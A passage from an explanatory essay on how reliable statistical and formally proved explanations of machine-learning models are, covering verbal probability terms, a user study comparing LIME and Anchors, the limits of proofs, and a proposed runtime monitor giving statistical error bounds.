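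Publishing a guideline does not necessarily fix this. *Verbal probabilities* compared people's interpretations with a set of official definitions and found that people took "almost no chance" to mean a higher probability than the definition, and "almost certainly" a lower one. Explanations written by language models may add another mismatch, since Duan and colleagues found that the models attach different numbers to such words than people do.

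Willems and colleagues recommend giving a number, alone or next to the word. They add that a number need not suggest false precision, because one can write "at least 80%".

### Do sampled explanations help people predict a system?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw some of a model's predictions, then explanations from LIME or Anchors, and tried to predict what the model would do on new inputs. They were told to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Two tasks used tables of personal data, and two used a system that answers questions about an image. The results after one explanation were:

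| Task | Correct when answering: no explanation | LIME | Anchors | Share answered: no explanation | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100% | 79.6% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Reoffending | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 63.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| First image | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 39.8% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second image | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 30.8% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

With Anchors, the students were rarely wrong and took 13 seconds per income prediction, compared with 28.5 with LIME. This is probably because a rule makes clear when it applies, whereas readers have to guess when LIME's weights apply.

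The students with Anchors also answered much less often. On the income task, they predicted about 43% of all cases correctly and none incorrectly, while those with LIME predicted about 61% correctly and 28% incorrectly. If answering "I don't know" does no harm, Anchors is the better choice when the harm from a wrong prediction is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one. The advantage in accuracy was also less consistent after a second explanation. On the income task, accuracy with Anchors fell to 87.4%, slightly below LIME's 89.9%, but on the reoffending task it was 95.8% with Anchors and 72.9% with LIME.

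This is good evidence that people can use statistical rules to predict typical cases. The new inputs on the tabular tasks were random records from the same datasets, so the students would rarely have seen the exceptions that a solver finds. The study did not include proved explanations, so it does not show whether a guarantee would have made the students more accurate or only more confident.

### Why a proof is not enough either

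A proof removes the doubt about sampling, but a decision can still go wrong for several reasons. The property may be the wrong one, as with the car that brakes for every person its software detects. This mistake is easy to make because perception is hard to specify. Bensalem and colleagues describe formal requirements for an uncrewed aircraft with conditions such as "horizontal intruder distance above 250". The distance is treated as known, but a sensor and a learned component have to estimate it and may get it wrong.

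The proof may also leave out part of the environment. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product itself. Rounding is one difference between the description and the running system. Bridge builders allow for such differences by making everything stronger than the calculation requires, but software has no general equivalent of extra strength.

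Proofs can contain mistakes too. If a proof is wrong, the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, so there was no good way to decide how much confidence a proof deserves.

Inputs can also fall outside the set that the proof covers. On the unit square, the small network's output provably never exceeds 1, but if a faulty sensor reports 1.5 while the other reports 0, the output is 1.5. If 10,000 independent inputs from actual use all lie inside the proved set, then with 95% confidence at most 0.03% of future inputs from the same distribution will lie outside it. Even if the system failed on all of those, its failure probability would be at most 0.03%. The proof rules out failures inside the set, even on measure-zero subsets, and the sample provides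 a bound on how often inputs fall outside it.

Finally, an explanation can be too long to use. This is mainly a problem for proved explanations, which can list hundreds of pixels, but it also affects statistical ones. Ribeiro and colleagues show an anchor with nine conditions, including the person's country, race, age, sex and occupation, for an income prediction that the model made with a probability of only 57%. Almost any change to the person's record would have changed the prediction. The rule is accurate, but the reader learns very little from it except that the case was borderline.

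### The case for provable statistical guarantees

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for a guarantee with both an error bound ε and a confidence level 1 − δ. Engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional safety-critical program may be perfect, but this argument is not credible for neural networks because their failures are so easy to find. Large networks also cannot be verified exactly.

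Their proposal is to guarantee the behaviour of the network together with a runtime monitor, a second program that checks every input and can reject the network's decision. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Record the network's past decisions, with the inputs or the features it computed from them.
2. Group similar cases and enclose each group in a box.
3. Mark each box as positive if the decisions in it were good and negative if they were bad.
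4. In use, accept decisions that fall in a positive box and reject those in a negative one.

The recorded cases in a box give a statistical bound on the error there. A separate bound covers how often a new input lands in a marked box. Suppose the monitor accepts 90% of inputs, and at most 0.3% of the accepted decisions are wrong. The combined system then acts wrongly on at most 0.27% of all inputs, and a human, a simpler controller or some other fallback has to handle the remaining 10%. The guarantee has to come with the acceptance rate, because a monitor that rejected every input would allow no wrong decisions but would be useless.

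This seems a sensible direction because it does not require a perfect network, but it is still only a proposal. Bensalem and colleagues leave deriving the combined guarantee to future work, along with extending guarantees from individual components, whose failures may be correlated, to a whole vehicle. The analyst would also need to estimate the error in each box from fresh cases, not those used to place the boxes. The statistical bound also offers no protection against an attacker who searches for the worst input inside a positive box.

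### What should accompany the word "usually"

A reader can decide whether to rely on a tendency only if the person reporting it also gives the set of inputs, the distribution, the size of the sample, the resulting bound and any known exceptions. For the statement "the small network's output is usually at least 0.0001", these could be:

- **Set:** all pairs of readings from 0 to 1.
- **Distribution:** uniform over the unit square, not taken from sensors in use.
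- **Sample:** 1,000 independent draws, with the claim fixed beforehand and no failures.
- **Bound:** the claim fails on at most 0.3% of such inputs, with 95% confidence.
- **Known exceptions:** every pair of readings that differ by less than 0.0001, including all equal pairs.

If a system changes over time, the list should also include its version, because retraining can invalidate the sample. An engineer who wants to use the network to compare two accurate sensors can see from the distribution and the exceptions that the 0.3% does not apply, because those sensors will produce nearly equal readings.
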